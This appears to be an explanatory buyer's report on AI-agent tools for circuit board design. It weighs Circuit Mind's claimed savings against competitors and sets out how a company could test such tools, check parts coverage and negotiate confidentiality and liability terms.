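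ABB, which makes electrical equipment, ran into these problems with a much more powerful circuit. *Power Circuit AI*, by Hetrich, Sahu and colleagues, describes how AI agents designed a drive for a 1.5-kilowatt, 400-volt motor from a short written request. One agent chose the specification, others selected parts and wrote the schematic, and another placed the parts before an automatic router drew the tracks. The agents corrected errors until the checks passed. The finished board had every connection in the netlist and passed the DRC.

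The experts who reviewed it still found serious faults. The agents had packed the power switches together without leaving room for a heatsink. All the tracks had the same width, whether they carried motor current or a control signal. The large capacitors were too far from some of the switches. The layout also didn't always meet the minimums for **clearance** and **creepage**, the shortest distances between conductors through the air and along the board's surface. A gap of 0.2 millimetres is normal between 3-volt signals, but several hundred volts can require several millimetres. The layout presumably passed the DRC because nobody had entered the larger minimums.

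The distance to the capacitors matters because a longer current loop has more inductance, which causes a voltage spike when a switch turns off:

peak voltage = supply voltage + loop inductance × rate of change of current

Assuming an inductance of 100 nanohenries, switching off 4 amps in 20 nanoseconds would cause a 20-volt spike. The drive's supply is about 565 volts and its switches are rated for 1,200, so they would withstand the spike. A drive with much higher currents would have less margin. The missing heatsink space and the unsafe gaps look more urgent.

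*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 115 systems that use AI agents, mostly for chip design, and concluded that success in one tool doesn't show that the next can use the result. The next tool also needs the right constraints, library versions and settings. For a board, this means a clean report from AVE applies only to the exact revision AVE checked. If someone changes the regulator during layout, the team has to check the schematic again.

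A practical safeguard is to send a page of layout notes with the schematic, covering high currents, dangerous voltages, hot parts, antennas and parts that must sit close together. The engineer should turn as many notes as possible into rules that the DRC can test, and check the rest by eye.

### What only the prototype can show

The manufacturer usually tests the bare boards first. In a flying probe test, moving needles touch pairs of pads to find broken tracks and short circuits. After assembly, cameras look for missing or crooked parts, and X-rays can reveal bad solder joints hidden under chips. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how engineers then power up the board for the first time, a step called **bring-up**, before testing each function and finally the complete product.

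The early tests compare the board with its design files, so they can't detect a mistake in the design itself. For example, a flying probe would confirm that the greenhouse sensor's antenna is properly connected even if the design mistakenly placed it beside the batteries.

That mistake might first appear as a battery problem. Suppose the sensor draws 5 microamps while idle and 20 milliamps for one second every ten minutes to take and send a reading. The transmission adds 20,000 ÷ 600 = 33 microamps on average, for a total of 38, which is below the limit of 57 microamps for two years of battery life. If the weak antenna forces the sensor to send each reading three times, the average rises to 105 microamps and the batteries last about 13 months.

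On a workbench a metre from the base station, every message would get through the first time and the current would look fine. The engineer has to put the sensor in its case, take it to the far end of a real greenhouse and measure the current there. A simulation could have predicted the weak signal only if it had included the batteries, the case and perhaps the wet leaves around the sensor.

Some faults arise outside the design files, so simulating those files won't find them. A solder joint may crack when the board warms up, a supplier may deliver a bad batch of parts, or a chip may behave differently from its datasheet. Only measurements on hardware can find these faults, and a few prototypes may not be enough. If one unit in 20 has a bad joint, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten prototypes will have one.

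Other faults take months or years to develop. Srinivasan and colleagues mention the 2025 recall of Medtronic's Newport HT70 ventilators, whose circuit-board capacitors were failing, and a Ford recall over a board in the battery junction box that could short-circuit and overheat. Engineers can speed up ageing by running prototypes hot, cycling them between high and low temperatures or shaking them, but these tests take time even when the schematic and layout took only minutes. The 5,000-watt converter that PCBSchemaGen designed worked on its first power-up, which is encouraging but doesn't show how long the board will last.

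## Testing the claimed savings in time and cost

Circuit Mind says its customers have cut design time from months to weeks and parts costs by 25 percent. Dina reported that Circuit Mind's users include engineering teams at Emerson and Schneider Electric, two large makers of industrial equipment, and at unnamed "Fortune 5 companies". The company also said that engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, finished one design in four hours instead of two weeks.

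To judge any of these figures, a buyer needs to know what the customer measured, what it compared the result with, how many designs it counted and whether the boards worked. "Months to weeks" is especially loose, because it could describe a cut from two months to seven weeks or from six months to two weeks.

### What the customers have published

Neither Emerson nor Schneider Electric appears to have published its own account. *Circuit Mind B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a page on a site that collects customer stories, lists APAG, Design 1st, Ethiot, Nextech and Los Alamos as customers. Going by the titles, APAG used the software to prepare a quick bid for a car lighting project, and Design 1st and Nextech used it for prototypes. Speed is useful for bids and prototypes, but they don't show how the boards perform in production.

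In 2024, West named Trek Bikes, National Instruments and Fuji as customers. Emerson bought National Instruments in 2023, so those two names may refer to the same engineers. A buyer could ask whether the 2024 customers still pay for the software, since a renewal after two years would be better evidence than a new customer.

Los Alamos National Laboratory is the most promising source of evidence on the savings. Cox (2026), in *Circuit Mind Study Finds AI Automation Driving Measurable Gains in Circuit Design*, reported that research published by Circuit Mind contained a "peer-reviewed assessment" by the laboratory. Cox's short notice does not identify the board, the baseline or the result. Buyers should ask Circuit Mind for the assessment and find out whether journal referees or the engineers' own colleagues reviewed it.

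One case study is titled *How Los Alamos National Laboratory Saved 60 - 80 Hours with Circuit Mind*. That range is consistent with a cut from two working weeks, or 80 hours, to four hours, which saves 76. But a timesheet for a single design would give one number, so the range suggests that somebody estimated how long the job would have taken by hand. If so, the baseline was between 64 and 84 hours, and the work was done 16 to 21 times faster. It's also unclear whether Los Alamos built the board.

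### Comparisons with more detail

Researchers have rarely timed engineers using tools like these. King and colleagues list such user studies as future work for pcbGPT, but a few other projects do give times.

In *SchGen*, three users designed two devices with the paper's language model, while three experts did comparable designs by hand. A module with several sensors took 15 minutes with the model and 82 by hand, and a carbon dioxide monitor took 24 minutes with it and 128 by hand. The researchers then had both boards made. The monitor responded to human breath and took readings of indoor air for 12 hours. The paper reports testing only the gyroscope on the sensor module, although the board was also meant to sense pressure, light, sound and more.

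*TypedSchematics* (2025) tested a design tool that catches connection errors as users join ready-made circuit blocks. Participants took 4.2 minutes to complete the schematic with this tool and 16.6 minutes with Autodesk's Fusion 360, so the new tool was 3.9 times faster. Layout took 2.5 minutes with the new tool and 2.9 minutes with Fusion 360, which was not a significant difference. Over both stages, the new tool was 2.9 times faster.

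The PCBSchemaGen poster by Zou and colleagues reports that the software takes about 2.4 minutes and a PhD graduate takes about two hours. Those times make the software 50 times faster, although the poster's headline figure is 37. If an engineer then spent half an hour checking the result, the whole process, including the check, would be only 3.7 times faster.

People spent 38.5 hours on Quilter's layout project. Designers estimated that the same work would take 428 hours by hand, according to Electronics Lab, but that estimate is less reliable than a measurement would be.

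| Comparison | Times faster | Source of the time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| *TypedSchematics*, joining blocks | 3.9 | Measured on the same task |
| *SchGen*, two boards | 5.5 and 5.3 | Measured, three experts on comparable tasks |
| Quilter, one two-board computer | 11 | Designers' estimate |
| Los Alamos, one design | about 20 | Unknown, perhaps an estimate |
| PCBSchemaGen | 50 | "About two hours" for a PhD graduate |

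These tools do different jobs, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Still, the smallest gains come from the most careful comparisons, as one would expect if loose baselines inflate the other reported gains.

### Where a 25 percent saving can come from

Suppose the parts for an old board cost $20. Its designer was in a hurry and reused parts from an earlier product, and nobody has looked at the list since. ACE finds a version for $15, a saving of 25 percent. But an engineer who spent a day on the same problem might have got the cost down to $17. Only the last $2, or 12 percent of $17, would then be due to ACE, and the other $3 would come from somebody trying to make the board cheaper.

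The comparison also has to use the same order quantity, the same day's prices and the same requirements. In Adesanmi's 2024 demonstration, ACE's low-power design cost twice as much as its cheapest one. Anyone who used the low-power design as the baseline could report a 50 percent saving without improving anything.

Publishing only the best results can make savings look larger than is typical, even when every measurement is accurate. If 20 customers' parts costs changed by evenly spaced amounts, from a 10 percent increase to a 28 percent saving, their average saving would be 9 percent. If the seller published only the best three, readers would see an average of 26 percent. Most companies advertise their best results, so buyers should ask for the median saving across all customers and how many customers tried the software and gave up.

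The total saving depends on how many boards are made. Saving $5 a board comes to $50,000 on 10,000 boards, but only $250 on 50. If the board is already on sale, changing its parts may mean repeating safety and radio tests, which could easily cost more than $250.

### What the Los Alamos figure does to a schedule

Cutting 80 hours to four is a twentyfold gain on that task. Suppose the task is part of a 20-week project and everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 18.1 weeks, which is 9.5 percent less. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

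overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − task's share of the time + task's share ÷ task speed-up)

The overall speedup here is 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 20), or about 1.1. A tool that sped up the task 100-fold would do it in 48 minutes, but the project would finish only about three hours earlier than with ACE.

Even the 9.5 percent saving depends on what the four hours included. An ACE run takes one to ten minutes, so people presumably spent most of that time on tasks such as drawing the block diagram and comparing the results. If engineers then needed two more days to check the generated schematic, the speedup would be fourfold and the project would be 7.5 percent shorter.

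A project may, however, repeat the task. If the 20 weeks include three two-week passes, ACE could save up to 5.7 weeks, or 28 percent. That estimate is probably high, because later passes often change only part of a design.

A firm can also benefit without finishing any one product much sooner. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, saving 76 hours of their work is worth about $4,750. Adesanmi told Altium that an engineer might design ten circuits a year. Saving 76 hours on each would free almost five months a year for other work.

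Avoiding a single respin could matter more. At Adesanmi's figure of about a month each, taken here as four weeks:

| Change to the 20-week project | New length | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The two-week task takes four hours | 18.1 weeks | 9.5% shorter |
| The team avoids one respin | 16 weeks | 20% shorter |
| Both | 14.1 weeks | 29.5% shorter |
| The task takes four hours, but a missed error adds a respin | 22.1 weeks | 10.5% longer |

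AVE would therefore save about as much time as ACE if it prevented a respin on every second project, and ACE would save no time overall if its designs caused an extra respin that often. Circuit Mind doesn't appear to have published how many respins its customers had before and after adopting the software.

### "100 times faster" and "40 years"

Adesanmi's pitch for the funding claimed that software teams are "shipping 100 times faster with AI" while the electronics industry hasn't changed in 40 years. Taken literally, a software team that used to release a product once a month would now release one about three times a day. AI has made programming much faster, but the quotation includes no source for the figure or definition of "shipping", which could mean lines of code, releases or finished products. By Amdahl's law, finishing products 100 times faster would require cutting total working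 time, including testing and deciding what to build, by at least 99 percent.

He used to be more cautious about electronics. In 2024 he told Altium that an engineer who designs ten circuits a year could "probably, or maybe" do a hundred with AI, and he expected a hundredfold gain in ten years' time. But if software had instantly done the routine work that took up 80 percent of his time at BAE Systems, he would have been only five times as productive.

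Boards also have to be manufactured. With a three-day turnaround at the factory, a design cycle would take at least three days even if design and testing took no time. It could therefore be 100 times faster only if the old cycle took at least 300 days.

The "40 years" claim is partly fair, since the companies behind OrCAD and Altium Designer both started in 1985. But design tools are still changing. Twelve days after Circuit Mind's announcement, All About Circuits reported that the toolmaker Zuken had added AI to its CR-8000 software for schematics, checking and layout. A buyer should therefore compare ACE with the best tools available to it today.

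### A trial a buyer could run

A company with a few engineers and an archive of old boards can get better evidence than Circuit Mind has published. It should choose the boards itself, for example the last ten it finished, and write down in advance what it will measure. If it drops difficult boards partway through, its results will also come from selected cases.

The company can test AVE on old designs with known errors. It needs each schematic as it was before review, without any comments or revision notes that give the faults away, and a list of the faults that reviewers, prototypes and customers later revealed. It should also check whether engineers wrote any of the company's rules because of a fault on one of these boards. If they did, AVE will find that fault easily, so catching it is weak evidence of how well AVE will find new ones.

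The company should run an ERC first and give AVE credit only for faults the ERC missed. An engineer then has to investigate every finding that isn't on the list, since it may be a real fault nobody had noticed. The list needs about 40 errors to give a usable detection rate. Counting the errors that caused a respin separately also helps, because a checker that finds eight faults out of ten but misses the two that forced a new board would have saved less time than one that found only those two.

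A company can test ACE by having two engineers each design the same new board, one with ACE and one with the company's usual tools, with a coin toss deciding who uses which. Over six boards, each engineer should use ACE three times so that a difference in skill doesn't distort the result. One person shouldn't design the same board twice, because the second attempt will benefit from the first. If ACE made no difference, it would still have a 1 in 64 chance of being faster on all six boards.

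Both engineers need the same written brief, prices and instructions about cost. The comparison should also include the time spent on the brief, because writing a detailed one involves some of the design work. In the *SchGen* tests, 33 percent of the connections GPT-5.5 made were right when the request was short, and 64 percent were right when it specified components and connections.

The company would have designed these boards by hand anyway, so the extra cost of designing them twice is mostly the ACE version. At four hours each, six ACE designs would take 24 hours plus checking. If they took 80 hours each, all six would cost about $30,000 in salaries, but the company could stop after the first two.

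For a blind review, somebody puts both schematics into the same ECAD tool and drawing style and removes ACE's notes, so that reviewers can't tell which is which. Reviewers can use the scoring method in *SchGen*, counting missing or wrong parts, then wrong connections, and finally judging whether the whole circuit would do its job. They accept an unusual design if it meets the request. Six experts using this method fully agreed on 478 of 500 schematics, so two reviewers are probably enough for a trial, though both may miss the same fault.

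The company should therefore also build prototypes of both versions and test every requirement on them. The time this takes differs from product to product, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, so a fair test compares two versions of the same board.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Total engineer hours, including the brief, review, corrections and missing footprints | Whether ACE saves work or moves it from drawing to checking |
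| Weeks until a prototype meets the requirements | Whether the product would reach customers sooner |
| Parts cost | How much ACE saves compared with an engineer who is also trying to save money |
| Faults found in blind review | Whether the faster designs contain more mistakes |
| Known errors that AVE misses | How much checking engineers still have to do themselves |
| AVE's false alarms, and the hours spent on them | What it costs to use AVE's findings |
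| Prototype results | Whether both versions work, and which faults every reviewer missed |

Six boards are enough to detect a large difference in hours, but too few to reveal much about respins. If ACE cut the share of boards that need a respin from 50 to 25 percent, a company would have to design about 55 boards with ACE and 55 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Few companies could afford that, so they have to use the faults found in review and on the prototypes as an early indication.

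If ACE saves time but adds faults, the company can then compare the two in dollars. Suppose ACE saves 50 hours per design, worth about $3,100, but the extra faults seem likely to cause a respin on one more board in ten. At $20,000 in salaries per respin, the added risk costs $2,000 per design, so ACE still saves about $1,100 before its licence fee. If the faults seem likely to cause a respin on one more board in five, the added risk costs $4,000 and the company is better off without ACE.

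## Choosing between Circuit Mind and its competitors

A company that compares ACE only with its usual tools could miss a better or cheaper product. It should first decide which job it wants to speed up, because most of the alternatives do only one or two jobs. A team that draws schematics quickly but keeps finding mistakes on its prototypes needs a design-checking tool more than it needs ACE.

### What each product does

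The closest rival to ACE is Celus, a Munich company whose software also turns functional blocks into a schematic and a bill of materials. Flux goes further, since engineers draw both the schematic and the board in it. *Flux adds AI tools for 3D-printable PCB enclosures* (Mitra, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Flux added AI tools that design a 3D-printable case and update it when the board changes. Leaving Flux may be difficult. Quilter, which would like to win Flux's customers, warns that there is no one-click way to move a Flux project to another ECAD tool, and that most people would have to rebuild the schematic and board from exported files. A buyer should therefore test an export before relying on either company's claims.

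AVE competes with AllSpice's DRCY, CADY and Cadstrom. According to Dumont and colleagues, who work for AllSpice, CADY turns datasheets into a database of formal rules and checks an uploaded netlist and parts list against them. They describe Cadstrom as a mix of physics simulation and generative AI that covers layouts as well as schematics. Because AllSpice competes with both, buyers should confirm these descriptions with CADY and Cadstrom.

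Quilter takes a schematic and an empty board file from Altium or KiCad and returns finished layouts in the same format, according to the software directory SourceForge.

The established ECAD suppliers are also adding agents. In July 2026 Cadence, which makes OrCAD and Allegro, introduced AuraStack, a group of agents that plan a board, place and route it, and analyse its heat, interference and mechanical stress. Cadence claims up to 15 times higher productivity and up to twice as fast a route to market, according to Read's *Cadence introduces AuraStack AI Super Agent*. By Amdahl's law, both figures can hold for the same project if the accelerated tasks take up about 54 percent of the original schedule, since 1 ÷ (0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 15) = 2.0. That is a large share of a schedule that also has to include building and testing prototypes.

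Siemens has a similar system for chips and boards, the Fuse EDA AI Agent. Its agents test their decisions against Siemens' own simulation and checking software, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens advances self-verifying agentic AI workflows for semiconductor and PCB design*. Altium Develop, a collaboration platform, has a more modest feature. It warns about shortages, price rises and discontinued parts, and suggests drop-in replacements, according to Altium's *Manage Multiple ECADs*.

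A company can also connect a general-purpose language model to KiCad, which is free. pcbGPT did roughly this with good results on small circuits, but it also required building the part search, the datasheet reader and the checks around the model.

| Product | Stage | Input | Output | ECAD tools | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Parts and schematic | Block diagram, requirements | Schematic, bill of materials | Altium Designer, OrCAD, DipTrace and others (2024 list) | Customer stories, Los Alamos assessment |
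| Celus | Parts and schematic | Requirements, functional blocks | Schematic, bill of materials, footprints | Altium Designer, KiCad, Siemens, Autodesk Fusion | Company's own time savings |
| Flux | Schematic, layout, case | Design drawn in Flux, description of the case | Board design, printable case | Its own; hard to transfer, according to Quilter | Product descriptions |
| AVE | Schematic check | Schematic, datasheets, company rules | Findings | Customer's existing tool (ask which) | No error rates |
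| DRCY | Schematic check | Schematic, datasheets, checklists | Comments on the schematic | Altium, OrCAD, KiCad, other Cadence formats; Xpedition in beta | Selected examples, no error rates |
| CADY | Schematic check | Netlist, parts list | Findings | Uses exported files | Competitor's description |
| Cadstrom | Schematic and layout check | Schematic, layout | Findings | Ask the company | Competitor's description |
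| Quilter | Layout | Schematic, empty board | Several layouts | Altium, KiCad | Design files of a two-board computer |
| AuraStack | Planning to layout | System plan, constraints | Routed board, physics analysis | Cadence Allegro | Company's own speed figures |
| Siemens Fuse | Several stages | Design data, instructions | Work done and checked in Siemens tools | Siemens | Product descriptions |
| Altium Develop | Review, parts alerts | Existing project | Comments, replacement parts | Altium, OrCAD, KiCad, EAGLE, PADS | Product descriptions |
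| General model with KiCad | Depends on the setup | Written request, datasheets | KiCad files | KiCad | Research tests, mostly on older models |

The entry for DRCY doesn't show that AllSpice lists its support for Siemens' Xpedition as a beta version whose coverage may change. Dumont and colleagues include Xpedition among the formats that DRCY analyses, without that caveat. A buyer that uses Xpedition should try DRCY on its own files.

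### What happened to Celus

In July 2022, Celus raised a $25 million Series A led by Earlybird Venture Capital, according to SiliconANGLE's *Celus grabs $25M in Series A funding* (2022). Celus's plan closely resembled Circuit Mind's. Users would describe what they needed, and the software would choose parts by suitability, price and availability and work out how to connect them. Celus claimed its software cut board design time by up to 90 percent. More than 1,800 engineers already used the platform, and the company planned to expand in the United States.

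Four years later, Celus has the same chief executive and an office in Austin, Texas. It also now reaches engineers through much larger companies. The chipmaker NXP runs its Block Diagram Designer on Celus's software, according to Celus (2026). Siemens, a client in 2022, was promoting Celus alongside its own PCB tools by November 2024, according to Siemens' *CELUS*, a collection of blog posts. In 2025 Celus added price, life-cycle and supply data to its parts list, according to I-Connect007's *CELUS Drops BOM on Electronics Design Complexity*.

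However, Celus now advertises a smaller time saving of up to 75 percent. That would leave ten hours of work on a 40-hour job, compared with four at the old figure. The two figures may cover different tasks, and both describe the best case.

Celus also calls its output "a structured starting point rather than a finished design". SiliconANGLE had described a kind of floor plan that would show where each component should go on the board. According to Celus's *Output Files*, users now download a PDF report, a parts list and a project package for their ECAD tool, where they do the layout.

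Celus is an encouraging precedent for Circuit Mind's survival, but a less encouraging one for its plan to automate more stages of design. With $25 million and four years, Celus built a product that NXP was willing to offer its own customers, but engineers still do the detailed work. Celus didn't have today's language models for much of that time, so Circuit Mind may get further with similar funding. This evidence doesn't show how many working boards Celus's users have produced.

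### How the round compares with chip-design deals

Chip design startups have raised much more than Circuit Mind. ChipAgents, which makes AI agents that design and test chips, raised $60 million in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*). Its total is now about $134 million, four times Circuit Mind's, and it raised nearly all of that within a year. In October, Vinci raised $250 million at a $1.5 billion valuation for software that simulates heat and other physics in chips. Its chief executive said the next step was to go from two pilot deployments with customers to 20 (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*), so a large round is poor evidence that many engineers use a product.

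Some chip startups raise about as much as Circuit Mind. Agentrys raised $24.5 million in August (Metinko, 2026, *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design*), and Architect Labs raised $24 million in June in its seed round alone (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). Some of the largest sums go to companies that don't specialize in chips. Nominal, which sells software for hardware engineering more generally, raised $240 million in November at twice Vinci's valuation (IT Business Net, 2026, *Nominal Raises $240M at a $3B Valuation*).

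One reason for the interest in chips, according to Dina's article on Vinci, is that heat has become a bigger problem as AI chips grow larger and more complex. Another is probably the cost of mistakes. Dumont and colleagues put a board respin at tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the first batch of an advanced chip can cost millions. If a checker prevented one failed manufacturing run in every ten designs, it would be worth $3,000 per design at $30,000 a run and $500,000 per design at $5 million a run, so a seller of chip software can charge more.

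### Is a specialist worth paying for?

Circuit Mind's component data is a good reason to choose it over a general-purpose model. In the PCBSchemaGen tests, giving an open model checked facts about each chip roughly tripled its pass rate. Circuit Mind has spent years collecting such facts, and ACE combines them with current prices and stock. A company using a general model with KiCad would have to build a similar collection or let the model read every datasheet from scratch.

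However, language models now do much of the work of building such a library, as one did for PCBSchemaGen. As models improve, competitors will be able to produce component data more cheaply. Finding errors in that data is harder. A specialist with many customers has an advantage there because, when one customer finds a mistake, it can correct the part's data for all of them.

Specialists also benefit from better general models. DRCY uses Anthropic's models by default and can use others, so AllSpice doesn't have to compete with the AI laboratories. Its customers pay for the datasheet search, the repeated reviews and the comments on the schematic. During a trial, a buyer can test what these features are worth by giving a general model the same boards from past projects and the same datasheets. If the general model finds the same faults with no more false alarms, the buyer would be paying the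 specialist only for convenience.

Cadence claims that Maestro, its set of specialised language models for chip design, gives results up to 30 percent better than a general-purpose model (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). A lead of that size may not last. In the pcbGPT tests, a general model released only a few months after GPT-5.1 solved 50 percent more tasks than GPT-5.1 did. The two percentages measure different things, and Cadence can also retrain Maestro from a newer model, but a buyer shouldn't sign a three-year contract because of this year's lead.

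In September 2026, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with Synopsys (2026), an established chip-design supplier. This suggests that a general model is more useful to chip designers when it comes with their existing tools, and the same may be true for circuit board designers.

The established suppliers are probably a bigger threat to Circuit Mind than a general model on its own. Their agents can work with the whole project, including the layout and the constraints that often get lost when a schematic moves between tools. A team that works entirely in Allegro should therefore include AuraStack in its trial.

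Circuit Mind's best reply to the tool suppliers is that many companies use more than one design tool. A contract designer may have to deliver Altium files to one client and OrCAD files to another. Circuit Mind told EEJournal that it adds export formats when customers request them and can connect ACE to a customer's own parts library. AVE also checks designs against the customer's rules. But the suppliers can support other tools' files too, and Altium Develop already opens OrCAD, KiCad, EAGLE and PADS projects.

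Ownership matters too. The chipmaker Renesas has owned Altium since 2024. Altium (2025) promised to stay open to the rest of the industry, but Renesas still has an interest in which chips engineers choose. Buyers should ask every seller, including Circuit Mind, whether manufacturers pay for better placement in its recommendations.

ACE makes the most sense for a firm that prices or designs many boards for different clients, because the firm can spread the cost of the licence and training over all of them. A startup that designs two simple boards a year could begin with KiCad and a general model, and pay an experienced engineer to review the result.

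### What to settle before signing

A schematic can reveal how an unreleased product works, so confidentiality comes first. AllSpice's *Meet DRCY* promises never to train foundation models, the large general-purpose kind, on customer data. Dumont promises more broadly that AllSpice trains no models on it. The contract should contain the broader promise, because the narrower one would still allow a seller to train a small model of its own on the data. It should also cover any outside company whose language model processes the design.

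AllSpice hosts DRCY in the United States by default, but large customers can run it on their own servers with their own language model. Siemens' *Purpose-built EDA AI System* also offers an on-premises option, and Cadence will let customers run Maestro on-premises and train it further on their own designs. Circuit Mind doesn't appear to have published its terms on confidentiality, on-premises use or liability. Los Alamos has used ACE, which suggests that Circuit Mind can satisfy a cautious customer, although the design involved may not have been secret.

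Running the software in-house can change how well it works. If DRCY uses a weaker language model in-house, it may miss more faults than the cloud version did in a trial. ACE would lose its live prices and stock levels if the customer ran it without an internet connection. The buyer should therefore test the version it intends to install.

The choice also depends on whether the software covers the parts the company uses. I-Connect007 mentions recommendations from "millions of components" on Celus, but to draw a circuit, Celus needs a digital model of each part's pins, supply requirements and interfaces, not just its price and stock level. When the computer-module maker Variscite joined the platform in August 2026, the first phase covered three modules. A seller's total number of parts may therefore be a poor guide to how many the software can fully connect.

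If a library has good models for 95 percent of the chips a company uses, and a board needs 20 different chips, the chance that the library has good models for all 20 is about 36 percent (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent coverage, it is 82 percent. The buyer can send the seller the bills of materials from its last ten boards and ask which parts have full models. It should also ask who adds missing parts, how long that takes and who checks the result.

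A parts list may also favour certain manufacturers. NXP's *Block Diagram Designer* suggests parts based on the design and "preferred suppliers". Engineers should find out who sets those preferences and whether users can change them.

Sellers generally leave responsibility for errors with the customer. NXP tells users who need specialised engineering guidance to consult a qualified professional, and AllSpice says engineers make the final decision on every issue. That is reasonable, but AllSpice also tells customers that "they only need to verify the issues DRCY flags". An engineer who followed that advice would skip manual checks of critical values, such as supply voltages, and would not catch any fault that DRCY missed.

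Software contracts often limit the seller's liability to the fees the customer has paid. Suppose a licence costs $20,000 a year, and a wrong component model leads to a recall of 10,000 devices at $30 each. If the limit were one year's fees, the customer would bear at least $280,000 of the $300,000 cost.

Customers can more realistically demand prompt notice of errors than unlimited liability for their products, which few startups could accept. Whenever Circuit Mind corrects a component model, it should tell customers exactly what was wrong and when the mistake entered the library. Customers who keep searchable bills of materials can then find the affected boards, perhaps before they order the next batch.
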